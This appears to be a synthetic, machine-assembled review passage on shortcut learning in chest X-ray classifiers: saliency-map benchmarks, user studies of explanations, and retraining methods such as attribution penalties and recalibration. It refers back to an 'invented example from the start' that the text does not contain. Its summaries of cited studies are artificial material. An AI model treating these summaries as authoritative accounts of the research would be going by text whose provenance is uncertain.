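Pahde and colleagues studied classifiers that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images, where patients with the condition have pacemakers more often than healthy people do. They used labelled examples to build a direction for "pacemaker" in a classifier's activations, then ranked other radiographs by how far their activations extended along it. The highest-ranked images without a pacemaker label contained pacemakers that the labelling had missed. Directions generally identified such images better than the best single neuron, but only in some layers.

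The researchers also brightened the images of patients with an enlarged heart, which added a confound with no particular location. They could not see it clearly when they grouped neurons by their effect on predictions, but they detected it easily when they grouped the explanations of many images. With either method, a person still had to decide whether an unusual group reflected a shortcut or a rare but valid sign of disease.

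### Asking a language model which features are spurious

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave that decision to a language model, then trained a classifier not to rely on the features the language model picked. They work at Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools and so has an interest in the result.

The researchers made the chest drain a perfect confound by taking 576 radiographs from CheXpert with both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 with neither. An existing chest X-ray network, RAD-DINO, converted each image into 768 numbers, and the researchers trained only a linear classifier on those numbers.

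They also trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. For each feature, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five radiographs that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and had the model score the feature from 0 to 10. In one prompt, they explained the problem with drains and asked whether the feature marked a tube or line. In the other, they asked only whether it marked something that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax.

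With a threshold of 8, the language model selected 24 features using the first prompt and 38 using the second, with 18 features in both sets. The second set included features for drains, heart-monitor leads, image borders and "burned-in portable/upright text and side markers". The model had therefore identified both the drain and the kind of marker that a hospital leaves on an image. The second prompt helped by mentioning medical devices, borders and burned-in text as examples of spurious cues.

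The researchers used the selected features to sort 600 further radiographs into those with more and those with less of the suspected cues. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gave them a direction v. They then retrained the linear classifier with a penalty on its reliance on that direction. In the gradient version, the loss is

L = (usual loss) + λ E[ (∇_z s · v)² ]

where s is the classifier's score, z is the list of activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose z consists of one number for the lung and one for the drain, with weights of 2 and 5, and v is the drain direction (0, 1). The slope along v is 5, so the penalty is 25λ, and training can reduce it by shrinking the weight on the drain. RAD-DINO itself does not change, so the drain remains just as easy to detect in the activations. The penalty removes the use of the drain and leaves its encoding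 alone.

Fel and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, each present or absent. This was 33.3 per cent after ordinary training on the confounded images and 56.0 per cent after training on balanced ones. They report that several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded balanced training. Penalising eight related directions worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains vary in which side they are on and the path they take.

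The improvement over 33.3 per cent is encouraging, but the target was low. Guessing would give about 50 per cent in every group, so with a score near 56 per cent, the repaired classifier still had little ability to diagnose its worst group. Each group had only 25 test patients, and an accuracy of 14 in 25 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 37 to 73 per cent. Small differences between the penalty and balanced training could therefore be due to chance.

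The procedure also needed more information about drains than the paper's word "autonomous" suggests. The language model saw no drain labels, but the researchers had used them to balance the 600 radiographs, and they chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. An engineer who did not suspect drains could not have taken either step. The experiment did not test the burned-in text separately, so it is unknown whether the original classifier relied on it.

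### What internal evidence adds to an attribution map

A sparse autoencoder may have separate features for things that appear in the same place, such as a collapsed lung and the drain that crosses it. An engineer can also rank a whole collection of images by a feature's activity, which makes it easier to find those that contain a marker. Pahde and colleagues ranked radiographs along their pacemaker direction in a similar way.

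Heat maps are still better at showing position. The method of Janizek and colleagues failed when the only relevant difference was whether a shape was at the top or bottom of the image, or on the left or right. Concept names can also mislead. On their skin photographs, the concepts labelled "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (kinds of bleeding under the skin) both represented ink marks. Pahde and colleagues trace a concept's direction back to the pixels to produce a heat map of the feature itself, which can help catch such errors.

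In a linear classifier on a frozen network, the weights show exactly how much the score depends on each direction. In a deeper network, a feature can be active and clearly named without affecting the output. Features in deeper networks are mainly useful for turning a vague suspicion about a bright corner into a specific one, such as burned-in "portable" text, and for providing a set of radiographs on which the engineer can edit that text and rerun the classifier.

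## Comparisons with radiologists and tests with users

An engineer finds a marker only if the explanation points to it and the engineer interprets the explanation correctly. Researchers have studied the first condition by comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines of disease, and the second by asking people to judge a model from its explanations.

### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

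Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well heat maps from seven attribution methods locate what a CheXpert classifier has detected. The methods were Grad-CAM and two of its relatives, integrated gradients, occlusion, and two techniques that distribute the score backwards through the network. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on a test set of 668 radiographs to provide the correct answers. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the first two is the human benchmark for the heat maps.

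A heat map has no edges, so the researchers kept only the pixels above a threshold and treated them as an outline. They scored it by intersection over union:

IoU = (area inside both outlines) / (area inside at least one outline)

They also computed a hit rate, the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel lies inside the radiologists' outline. The two measures can disagree. If the map highlights 4 per cent of the image, including all of a lesion that covers 0.5 per cent, the IoU is only 0.125, even though the map points to the right place.

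Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24.0 per cent below the human benchmark and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent for IoU and 65.9 per cent for hit rate. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the benchmark radiologists for consolidation and atelectasis, but its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding. Radiologists also disagree about where a hazy shadow ends, and their highest average IoU was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

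The fitted IoU rose by 0.566 between the smallest and largest examples of a finding, and fell by 0.425 between the least and most elongated. Some of this comes from how IoU is calculated, as the blob example shows, but the hit rate was also lower when a finding was small or had a complex shape. Grad-CAM probably has similar trouble with lead letters, which are small, and chest drains, which are long and thin.

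One of the ten findings was the presence of support devices, such as pacemakers and chest tubes, which are common confounds for other diagnoses. The classifier recognised devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest pixel of the map fell on a device in only 35.5 per cent of images, compared with a hit rate above 90 per cent for the radiologists. Because the label is the device itself, the model's use of other parts of the image is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some of the misses may still accurately show what the network used. The radiologists had instructions to leave out heart-monitor wires, which a network could use to predict that the patient also has a tube.

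### An outline that ignores the patient

Arun, Gaw and colleagues ran a harsher comparison in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), which a radiology journal published in 2021. They tested eight methods on one collection of chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax and another labelled for pneumonia. They treated each pixel's attribution as a prediction of whether the pixel lay in the diseased region, and scored each method by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are in the region, and recall is the share of the region that is highlighted.

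For comparison, the researchers averaged all the outlines in the training and validation images. This average is the same picture for every patient. They also trained networks specifically to locate the disease.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
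| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Of the eight methods, only XRAI located the disease better on either collection than the average outline, which is the same for every patient. XRAI uses integrated gradients to rank whole regions of the image. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located the disease better when the network had random weights than when it had been trained.

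However, XRAI failed another test on both collections. Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights layer by layer, and a method passed if its map ended up differing from the original at least as much as the maps of two different patients differ from each other. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM passed on both collections, although randomisation had hardly changed the maps from the two guided methods in the 2018 experiments on photographs. The pass mark in the chest X-ray study depends on how much a method's maps vary between patients, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

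The researchers also trained the same architecture twice from different random starts and compared the two networks' maps of the same radiographs. The structural similarity for SmoothGrad was 0.176 on the pneumothorax images and 0.270 on the pneumonia images, compared with 0.643 and 0.836 for XRAI. Two networks can reach the same accuracy by using different features, so low similarity does not necessarily mean that the maps are wrong.

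Adebayo and colleagues found weak similarity (0.33 to 0.41 for SmoothGrad) between faulty and sound models' maps of untagged images. According to the figures above, two ordinary chest X-ray networks had SmoothGrad maps that were even less similar. If the two studies scaled their maps comparably, a difference of that size is not evidence that either model is faulty.

A saliency map can also stay the same when it should change. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest radiographs in ways that lowered the AUC of a commercial prototype by 8.6 per cent without changing its saliency maps. Experts trying to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8 per cent of the time, so a user would have had little warning from either the map or the radiograph.

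### What a highlight outside the lungs is worth

All these localisation scores penalise a map for faithfully showing a shortcut. Arun and colleagues point out that much of a chest drain may lie outside the outline of the pneumothorax. If a network relies on the drain, a correct map will score poorly.

Saporta and colleagues give three possible explanations for a badly placed map. The model may be using a confound that the map correctly shows, the model may be sound and the map wrong, or both may be at fault. The localisation score is low in all three cases. They call the second case the nightmare scenario, because a faulty map would lead someone to reject a working model.

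An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose 20 per cent of the classifiers an engineer inspects rely on a marker in the corner. The first two rows of the table show assumed rates at which the map peaks outside the lungs, and the last two are calculated using Bayes' rule.

| | Precise maps | Imprecise maps |
|---|---|---|
| Peak outside the lungs, model relies on the marker | 90% | 60% |
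| Peak outside the lungs, model does not | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of reliance after a peak outside | 69% | 27% |
| Chance of reliance after a peak inside | 3% | 14% |

With precise maps, a peak outside the lungs raises the chance of a shortcut from 20 to 69 per cent. The engineer learns little from imprecise maps, because a peak outside the lungs raises the chance only to 27 per cent and a peak inside lowers it only to 14 per cent.

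Looking at more maps is of limited help, because a method that tends to drift towards the corners will do so on many images. The evidence is stronger if the peak follows the letter from one corner to another as the letter's position varies between radiographs, since random drift is unlikely to explain that. A method that traces sharp edges would produce the same pattern, though, so the engineer should still edit the letter and rerun the model.

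### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Even a precise map is useful only if its reader reacts to it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in the same 2022 paper with 200 participants, using classifiers that name dog breeds in photographs. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Thirty described themselves as machine-learning researchers and 21 as practitioners, while 52 had no familiarity with the field.

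Participants saw a model's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores, influential training images or no explanation. Some models were sound, and others relied on a planted signal. The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. All participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

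| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when people do not know what to look for.

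The table is a little more encouraging. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the researchers marked these differences as statistically significant. An engineer who is unsure about a model may investigate it, even if a 3 isn't a rejection. With influential images, the lower rating probably reflected general doubt, since the sound model also got a 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, participants rated the faulty model one point below the sound one.

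The warning did not widen that gap. TCAV users who received it rated both models one point lower, so the faulty model fell below the midpoint and the sound one was no longer recommended. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide an improvement. Still, this result may be due as much to greater suspicion as to better detection.

TCAV also has a practical advantage over a heat map here, because a participant who has been warned about the spurious signal can look for a bar labelled with it.

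It is uncertain how far these results apply to engineers who work on chest X-rays. An engineer would have more time and could edit images or retrain the model, which the participants could not. Only about a quarter of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, so the study may underestimate what a specialist can do. On the other hand, most people know what a dog looks like and can see that a text tag has nothing to do with its breed. Letters and wires are normal on a radiograph, and an engineer without medical training may not know which highlighted structures are evidence of disease. The faulty models' predictions also almost always followed the planted signal, and a real marker with a weaker effect would probably be harder to notice.

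### From a few maps to a claim about the whole model

People usually look at a few explanations and draw a general conclusion about the model, such as that it ignores the corners of the image. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) proposed a way to check such conclusions and tested it on text classifiers.

Their main example is a model that decides whether a film review is positive. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48. A reader might infer that the model gives at least that much weight to every word that is as positive as "memorable" or more so. Zhou and colleagues turn this into a rule with two parts, the features it applies to and the range in which their attributions should lie. They then measure it on the whole dataset:

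coverage = P(the rule applies to a feature)

validity = P(the attribution is in the range, given that the rule applies)

sharpness = 1 − P(a random feature's attribution is in the range)

The "memorable" rule covers 1.6 per cent of the words in the dataset and is valid for only 3.1 per cent of those. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raises validity to 90.4 per cent, but sharpness falls from 99.8 to 28.6 per cent because most words in the dataset have attributions in that range. The explanation for the original sentence may have been correct, and the mistake was to generalise from it.

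Zhou and colleagues also simulated readers who inspect 1, 10 or 30 explanations and form rules from them in several ways. With ten explanations, only one combination produced a rule that was more than 80 per cent valid, and it concerned common words such as "the". Rules that started from a belief about how the model should work had low validity overall. No human readers took part, so the results show how unreliable certain habits of generalising would be, but not how common those habits are.

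The same measurements would work for a suspected marker. Suppose an engineer sees a SHAP value of 0.5 on hospital A's token in one radiograph and concludes that the model relies heavily on the token. She could compute the value for all 400 test images that contain it. If it reaches 0.5 in 60 of them, the rule is 15 per cent valid, and the first image was unusual. Her general claim would be wrong, although the model may still rely on the token in those 60 images, which would be worth knowing.

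Negative conclusions need a similar check. If an engineer inspects n randomly chosen maps and none highlights a marker, the largest share of such maps that is still compatible with this result at the 95 per cent level is

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no saliency map highlights a marker, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of radiographs where it would be highlighted is 95 per cent after one map, 26 per cent after ten and about 10 per cent after thirty. Ten maps without the marker are therefore compatible with it being highlighted in a quarter of all radiographs.

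Wrong explanations can do more harm than missing ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 online participants tried to predict an image classifier's decisions on non-medical images after seeing a few examples. Participants who saw uninformative explanations with the examples did worse than those who saw none. A heat map that highlights a token the model ignores could have a similar effect, because it gives the engineer a specific but false idea of how the model works.

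### Tests with clinicians

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether radiologists or medical-imaging engineers can use explanations to discover a marker they didn't already know about. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that only a few studies have collected clinicians' views on explanations, and that those in medical imaging each covered a single type of image or task.

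Shi, Yao and colleagues (2025) built *MEDebiaser*, a system in which physicians look at explanations of individual predictions and correct the model's attention without going through an engineer. It addresses biases that come from rare labels and from conditions that often occur together, so it does not show whether physicians would spot a hospital's token. The radiologists who worked with Cooke and colleagues judged edited radiographs rather than explanations, and Fel and colleagues used a language model instead of people to sort suspicious features.

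A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw a model's prediction. It was 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In another of the eight, 118 participants who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual images to LIME and to a backpropagation method on measures of understanding, trust and satisfaction.

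Trust is an awkward measure of success for debugging, because an explanation that makes people trust a faulty model has failed, even if they are satisfied with it. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly. That method also gave the strongest false alarms in the planted-marker experiments, so an attractive map can mislead.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised survey, provides the most direct evidence on how clinicians respond to a visible shortcut. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states used a model's help to diagnose written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, 226 of them saw explanations with the model's predictions and 231 did not. Patient Safety Learning (2023), under the same title,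 reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 per cent with a standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 per cent when the model was systematically biased.

Explanations did not undo that harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes biased models whose explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An engineer looking for faults might do better, since these clinicians were diagnosing patients and not auditing the model, but the clinicians did have the medical knowledge to dismiss the irrelevant features they were shown.

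## Retraining experiments: removing the reliance once it is found

An engineer who knows that a classifier relies on a marker can edit the training images, change the mix of patients, alter the training procedure or correct the outputs. Each repair requires different information. To paint over a marker, the engineer must know where it is. To balance the data, they must know which hospital each image came from, and to penalise a heat map, they must have an outline of where the disease can appear.

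### Painting over markers and balancing hospitals

The easiest repair is to crop the images or paint over the marker, then retrain. This can't remove a difference in contrast or a chest drain that crosses the lung, and the paint can itself become a marker. If only hospital A's images have a token and a program covers each token with a black rectangle, the rectangle identifies hospital A just as well. Covering the same area in every hospital's images avoids this.

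Balancing makes the marker useless for predicting the disease without changing the images. If pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals, knowing the hospital does not help to predict it. Zech and colleagues resampled their patients in this way, and the internal and external AUCs of the balanced cohort were nearly equal. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, doubt that resampling would scale to many institutions. Resampling needs enough data and a known disease prevalence, and someone who has a trained model but not its training data cannot use it.

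Discarding images to equalise the hospitals' pneumonia rates can lose much of the data. In the invented example from the start, each hospital has 1,000 images, with 300 pneumonia cases at hospital A and 10 at hospital B. Discarding A's cases until its rate matches B's leaves 7 of the 300. Discarding B's healthy patients until its rate matches A's leaves only 33 images from B. The engineer could instead keep every image and give the rare ones more weight, but to reach the pooled rate of 15.5 per cent, each of B's ten pneumonia images would have to count about 18 times as much as a healthy one, and a network could memorise those ten images.

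*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) concludes that shortcuts arise when a confound is both unevenly distributed and easier to learn than the disease. Balancing the training data changes only the distribution. A bright letter is still easy to learn, so a network can exploit any imbalance that remains, for example between wards of the same hospital.

### Pretraining on a different disease

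Jabbour and colleagues looked for a fix that does not require knowing how strongly the confounder correlates with the diagnosis. They studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital. The confounders were patient attributes, such as age, sex and body mass index, rather than hospital markers.

The researchers first selected training patients so that a patient attribute, such as sex, coincided perfectly with congestive heart failure. In the 111 test patients, the two were unrelated. When the attribute was sex, the network's AUC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on data without the skew.

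For the repair, the researchers first trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise pneumonia, using data in which pneumonia was not associated with the attribute. They then froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on the skewed heart-failure data. Some signs, such as fluid in the lungs, help diagnose both conditions, and the pneumonia training did little to encourage features for age or sex.

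When age was the confound, this raised the AUC from 0.66 (95 per cent interval 0.54 to 0.77) to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). Pretraining on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert without the pneumonia stage worked less well. Performance also fell as the researchers unfroze more of the network, which is consistent with a small final layer having limited capacity to learn the shortcut.

The method needs a related task free of the confound, which may be hard to find for a hospital marker. A hospital with more pneumonia often has more heart failure too, so its token would predict both. Freezing the network also does not erase the marker from its features, so if the pneumonia network encodes the token, the last layer can still use it.

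### The loss function of an attribution penalty

An attribution penalty acts on the explanation during training. In the version that Sun and colleagues added to Attri-Net, the classifier pays for every part of its map that falls outside a permitted region. Leaving out the terms specific to Attri-Net, the loss is

L = L_class + λ [ 1 − Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| / Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| ]

L_class is the usual classification loss, which penalizes wrong diagnoses. Mᵢⱼ is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j, and its absolute value is used so that evidence for and against the disease counts equally. The mask Gᵢⱼ is 1 inside the permitted region and 0 outside, so the fraction is the share of attribution inside the region and the bracket is the share outside. λ sets the weight of the bracket relative to the classification loss.

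Suppose the absolute attributions add up to 4 over the heart and 6 over a tag in the corner, and the mask allows attribution only over the heart. The bracketed term is then 6/10, or 0.6. Halving every attribution leaves the term at 0.6, so the network can reduce the penalty only by changing where the attribution lies.

In Attri-Net, λ is 30 and the classification loss has a weight of 100. The other loss terms keep the counterfactual images realistic, the maps small, and the maps within each class similar.

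Few radiographs come with suitable masks. ChestX-ray8 has boxes around the disease for only 880 of its 108,948 images. For the rest, Sun and colleagues merged the available boxes for each disease into one generic mask, reasoning that organs lie in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray. The dataset had no boxes for edema or consolidation, so they used a square of 300 × 300 pixels on an image of 320 × 320. That square covers 88 per cent of the image and would probably include many corner markers.

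### Attri-Net before and after guidance

Sun and colleagues tested the penalty on the CheXpert images with the planted text "CXR-ROOM1", using a mask that allowed the centre of the image and excluded the text. With guidance, the text disappeared from the class centre for an enlarged heart, and confounder sensitivity fell from 0.747 to 0.002.

The main text reports classification scores for guided models only on the ordinary datasets, without the planted text. The table shows these AUCs alongside the share of attribution that falls inside the experts' boxes or outlines of the disease.

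| Collection | AUC without guidance | AUC with guidance | Attribution on disease, without | Attribution on disease, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.873 | 0.848 | 0.207 | 0.400 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.158 | 0.327 |
| VinDr-CXR, generic masks | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.075 | 0.156 |
| VinDr-CXR, a box for every finding | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.075 | 0.204 |

Guidance roughly doubled the attribution on the disease and slightly lowered the AUC in every row. Sun and colleagues suggest that the unguided models had scored higher by using irrelevant features. That is plausible, but a generic mask can also hide real signs of disease in unusual places, and on VinDr-CXR the precise boxes reduced accuracy less than the generic masks did. Even with guidance, at least 60 per cent of the attribution lay outside the experts' outlines.

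A fall in AUC could mean that retraining has removed the model's reliance on the planted text. With half of the diseased images tagged, the tag alone gives an AUC of 0.75, so a model that stops using it should score lower on tagged test images. Its score on untagged images should stay the same or improve.

### Adversarial guidance with lung masks

Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, replaced the fixed penalty with a second network. This discriminator receives either a real lung mask or the classifier's class activation map, H, and estimates the probability D that the input is a real mask. The two networks take turns to train. The classifier minimises

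L = L_class − 0.5 log D(H)

so it benefits when its heat map passes for a lung mask. After training, the researchers discard the discriminator, and the classifier needs no mask to diagnose new patients.

They define framing sensitivity as the tendency of a prediction to change when the surroundings of the evidence change. That definition calls for an editing test, but what they measured is the share of the activation map that lies outside the lungs:

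background share = E_out / (E_in + E_out)

where E_in and E_out are the sums of the map inside and outside the lung mask. For DenseNet-121, it fell from 0.325 to 0.270. The F1 score, which combines how many cases the model finds with how often its positive predictions are right, rose from 0.898 to 0.926. The background share fell by 0.05 to 0.06 in all nine networks tested, but 24 to 31 per cent of the map was still outside the lungs.

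A lower background share shows that training met the loss function's objective, but not that the predictions have become less sensitive to borders or text. The researchers also measured how often a prediction changed when they rotated the image. This rate fell from 11.8 to 9.8 per cent for DenseNet-121, but rotation leaves the markers in the picture, so the fall does not show that the model relies on them less.

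The study's data preparation may also have introduced a new confound. The four classes were normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and other lung opacity, and the researchers wanted 5,000 images of each. They discarded surplus images from the two larger classes and added copies to the two smaller ones, which they had flipped, rotated, blurred, brightened or darkened. By their counts, 73 per cent of the viral pneumonia images must have been altered copies, and none of the normal ones. Blur and mirrored letters therefore predicted the diagnosis in both the training and test images, and a lung mask does not remove blur. The researchers also made the copies before dividing the images into training and test halves, and they describe no step to keep copies of one radiograph in the same half.

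In a follow-up two months later, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, dropped the discriminator and used a simpler penalty:

L_map = max(0, E_out − E_in)

The penalty is zero unless more than half of the map lies outside the lungs. According to the study's own framing score, DenseNet-121 had only about 10 per cent of its map outside the lungs after ordinary training, so the penalty would be zero for at least four fifths of the images. The F1 score still rose from 0.899 to 0.931, perhaps because of a second penalty that discourages the network from depending on shape, texture or brightness alone. The researchers always tested the two penalties together, so their separate effects are unknown.

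Both studies used one public collection, and the researchers acknowledge the need for tests elsewhere. They also noticed that in some misdiagnosed patients, the guided map had shrunk to a small part of the lung and missed other important areas.

### Equalising performance across groups

Other repairs use groups of patients, such as those with and without a chest drain, instead of the map. They require a label for the confound, usually on every training image. Some methods give more weight to the group with the worst results, and others penalise the network if a second network can predict from its features whether a drain is present. Fel and colleagues' penalty on the drain direction is related.

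*On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applied five existing methods for reducing reliance on demographic shortcuts, such as a patient's race or sex, to classifiers for four diseases. It tested the results on the original dataset and at five external hospitals. The methods could close the performance gaps between groups on the original data, but the improvement often did not carry over to the other hospitals. Testing only on images from the training hospital would often have overstated the improvement.

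Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, compared several group methods for pneumothorax classifiers. In their training data, three quarters of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, and a quarter of the others did. They calculated the AUC separately for diseased patients with a drain against healthy patients without one, where the drain agrees with the diagnosis, and for diseased patients without a drain against healthy patients with one, where it contradicts the diagnosis. The AUCs are for DenseNet-121 on CheXpert.

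| Training | Drain agrees | Drain contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| Penalty if a second network can detect the drain (CDAN) | 0.691 | 0.675 |
| Ordinary, then recalibrated for each group | 0.73 | 0.73 |

When the drain contradicted the diagnosis, the ordinary model did much worse than guessing, ranking the healthy patient higher in 77 per cent of pairs.

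Recalibration worked best, although it leaves the network untouched. It rests on the observation that an ordinary classifier learns a separate starting probability for each group, here a high one for patients with a drain. Changing a probability r from the prevalence π in its own group to a common prevalence π* gives

r* = (π*/π) r / [ (π*/π) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r) ]

Suppose pneumothorax affects 75 per cent of the patients with a drain and 25 per cent of the others, and the common prevalence is 50 per cent. A healthy patient with a drain scores 0.60, and a diseased patient without one scores 0.45. The formula changes these scores to 0.33 and 0.71, so the diseased patient now scores higher. Kina and Petersen had the same aim, but they fitted a calibration curve to each group instead of using the formula directly.

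Recalibration compensates for the reliance, but the network's raw output still depends on the drain. Someone has to enter whether each new patient has a drain so that the system can apply the right curve. A rising curve also keeps the patients within a group in the same order, so recalibration cannot improve how the model ranks patients without a drain. This is the group in which the model has to distinguish an untreated pneumothorax from healthy lungs.

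The test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis, so small differences between methods mean little. Recalibration seems to have overcorrected the frozen foundation model MedSigLIP, because the AUC became higher on images where the drain did not match the diagnosis (0.874) than on images where it matched (0.757).

### Why a clean map does not prove the repair

If the loss function penalises attribution over a marker, training should produce a map without the marker, whether or not the model still relies on it. The same map is therefore not an independent test of the repair. In Attri-Net, the generator could even respond to the text by changing pixels over the heart, where the mask permits changes.

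A network that can no longer use the marker may instead identify the hospital from the scanner's texture in the lungs, since Zech and colleagues found that most regions of a radiograph were enough to identify its hospital. Suppose hospital A's scanner leaves a faint texture, with value 1 in A's images and 0 in B's, and A's images also have the marker. The table compares three models on an image from A with lung = 0.5. The attributions use a black baseline, and the last column shows how the score would change if hospital B had imaged the same patient.

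| Score | Attribution outside the lungs | Marker removed | Same patient at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × lung + 5 × marker − 4 | 83% | −5 | −5 |
| 2 × lung + 5 × texture − 4 | 0% | 0 | −5 |
| 2 × lung − 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The second model has a perfect explanation map, and its score does not change when the marker is removed. But it gives every patient at these two hospitals the same score as the first model did, and only the third model is repaired.

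A map that still shows the marker does not prove that retraining failed either. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some with a translucent watermark. The watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while the watermark's link to the class in training explained at most 3 per cent.

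The AUCs did distinguish the models. When watermarks became equally common on cats and dogs, the AUC of the networks trained on uneven watermarks fell from 0.92 to 0.79, while that of the networks trained on balanced watermarks stayed at 0.89. The images were photographs, but bright metal letters on a radiograph are at least as conspicuous as a translucent watermark.

### Edited images, separate groups and other hospitals

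The most direct check of the retrained model is to repeat the edit that exposed the shortcut. The engineer swaps the marker on many radiographs, runs the original and retrained models on each radiograph before and after the swap, and compares the average change in log odds with the change from a control patch. Retraining has removed the reliance on the marker if swapping it changes the retrained model's log odds no more than the control patch does. The test should exclude radiographs used to tune the strength of the penalty.

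Editing the marker cannot reveal that the model has switched to texture, so the engineer also needs groups of images in which the confound is absent or contradicts the diagnosis. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues ran one such test when they measured the drop after excluding images with drains, and Kina and Petersen's contradicting pairs are a harsher one. These groups are often small because the confound is common among the diseased. Jabbour and colleagues used a measure that needs no separate groups. They calculated how well the model's heart-failure output predicted the patient's age or sex in test data where neither was related to heart failure. The output predicted them less well after the repair. The same calculation would expose the second model in the table above if it used the hospital in place of age and included only patients without pneumonia.

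Testing on images from external hospitals can reveal reliance on cues that nobody has listed. If the original and retrained models are run on the same external images, the patients and labelling rules stay constant, so a difference between the two scores comes from the retraining. This test can still miss shortcuts that the hospitals share, such as chest drains.

### When the removed feature carried information

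Some features act as shortcuts but are also real evidence of disease. Jabbour and colleagues point out that older adults generally have a higher risk of pneumonia, so a model that recognises age may predict better at every hospital. The 2023 comparison at five external hospitals also found trade-offs between fairness and other measures, and questions whether removing demographic shortcuts is always beneficial.

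Masks can also remove useful evidence. A lung mask excludes most of the heart, so a penalty that suits pneumonia would make an enlarged heart harder to detect. In Kina and Petersen's experiment, recalibration cut the AUC from 0.995 to 0.73 for patients in whom the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis. At a hospital where most patients fit that pattern, the recalibrated model could look worse overall, even though the lost performance had come largely from recognising patients whom doctors had already treated.

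Part of the cost comes from asking for the wrong kind of equality. If 30 per cent of hospital A's patients have pneumonia and 1 per cent of hospital B's, even a model that reads the lungs perfectly will give A's patients a higher average score. A penalty that forces the two averages together would punish it for being right. Kina and Petersen's other method avoids this by comparing the groups within each diagnosis:

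L = ½ σ(average score of the diseased) + ½ σ(average score of the healthy)

where σ is the standard deviation across the groups. A perfect model has a loss of zero here, whatever the prevalence.

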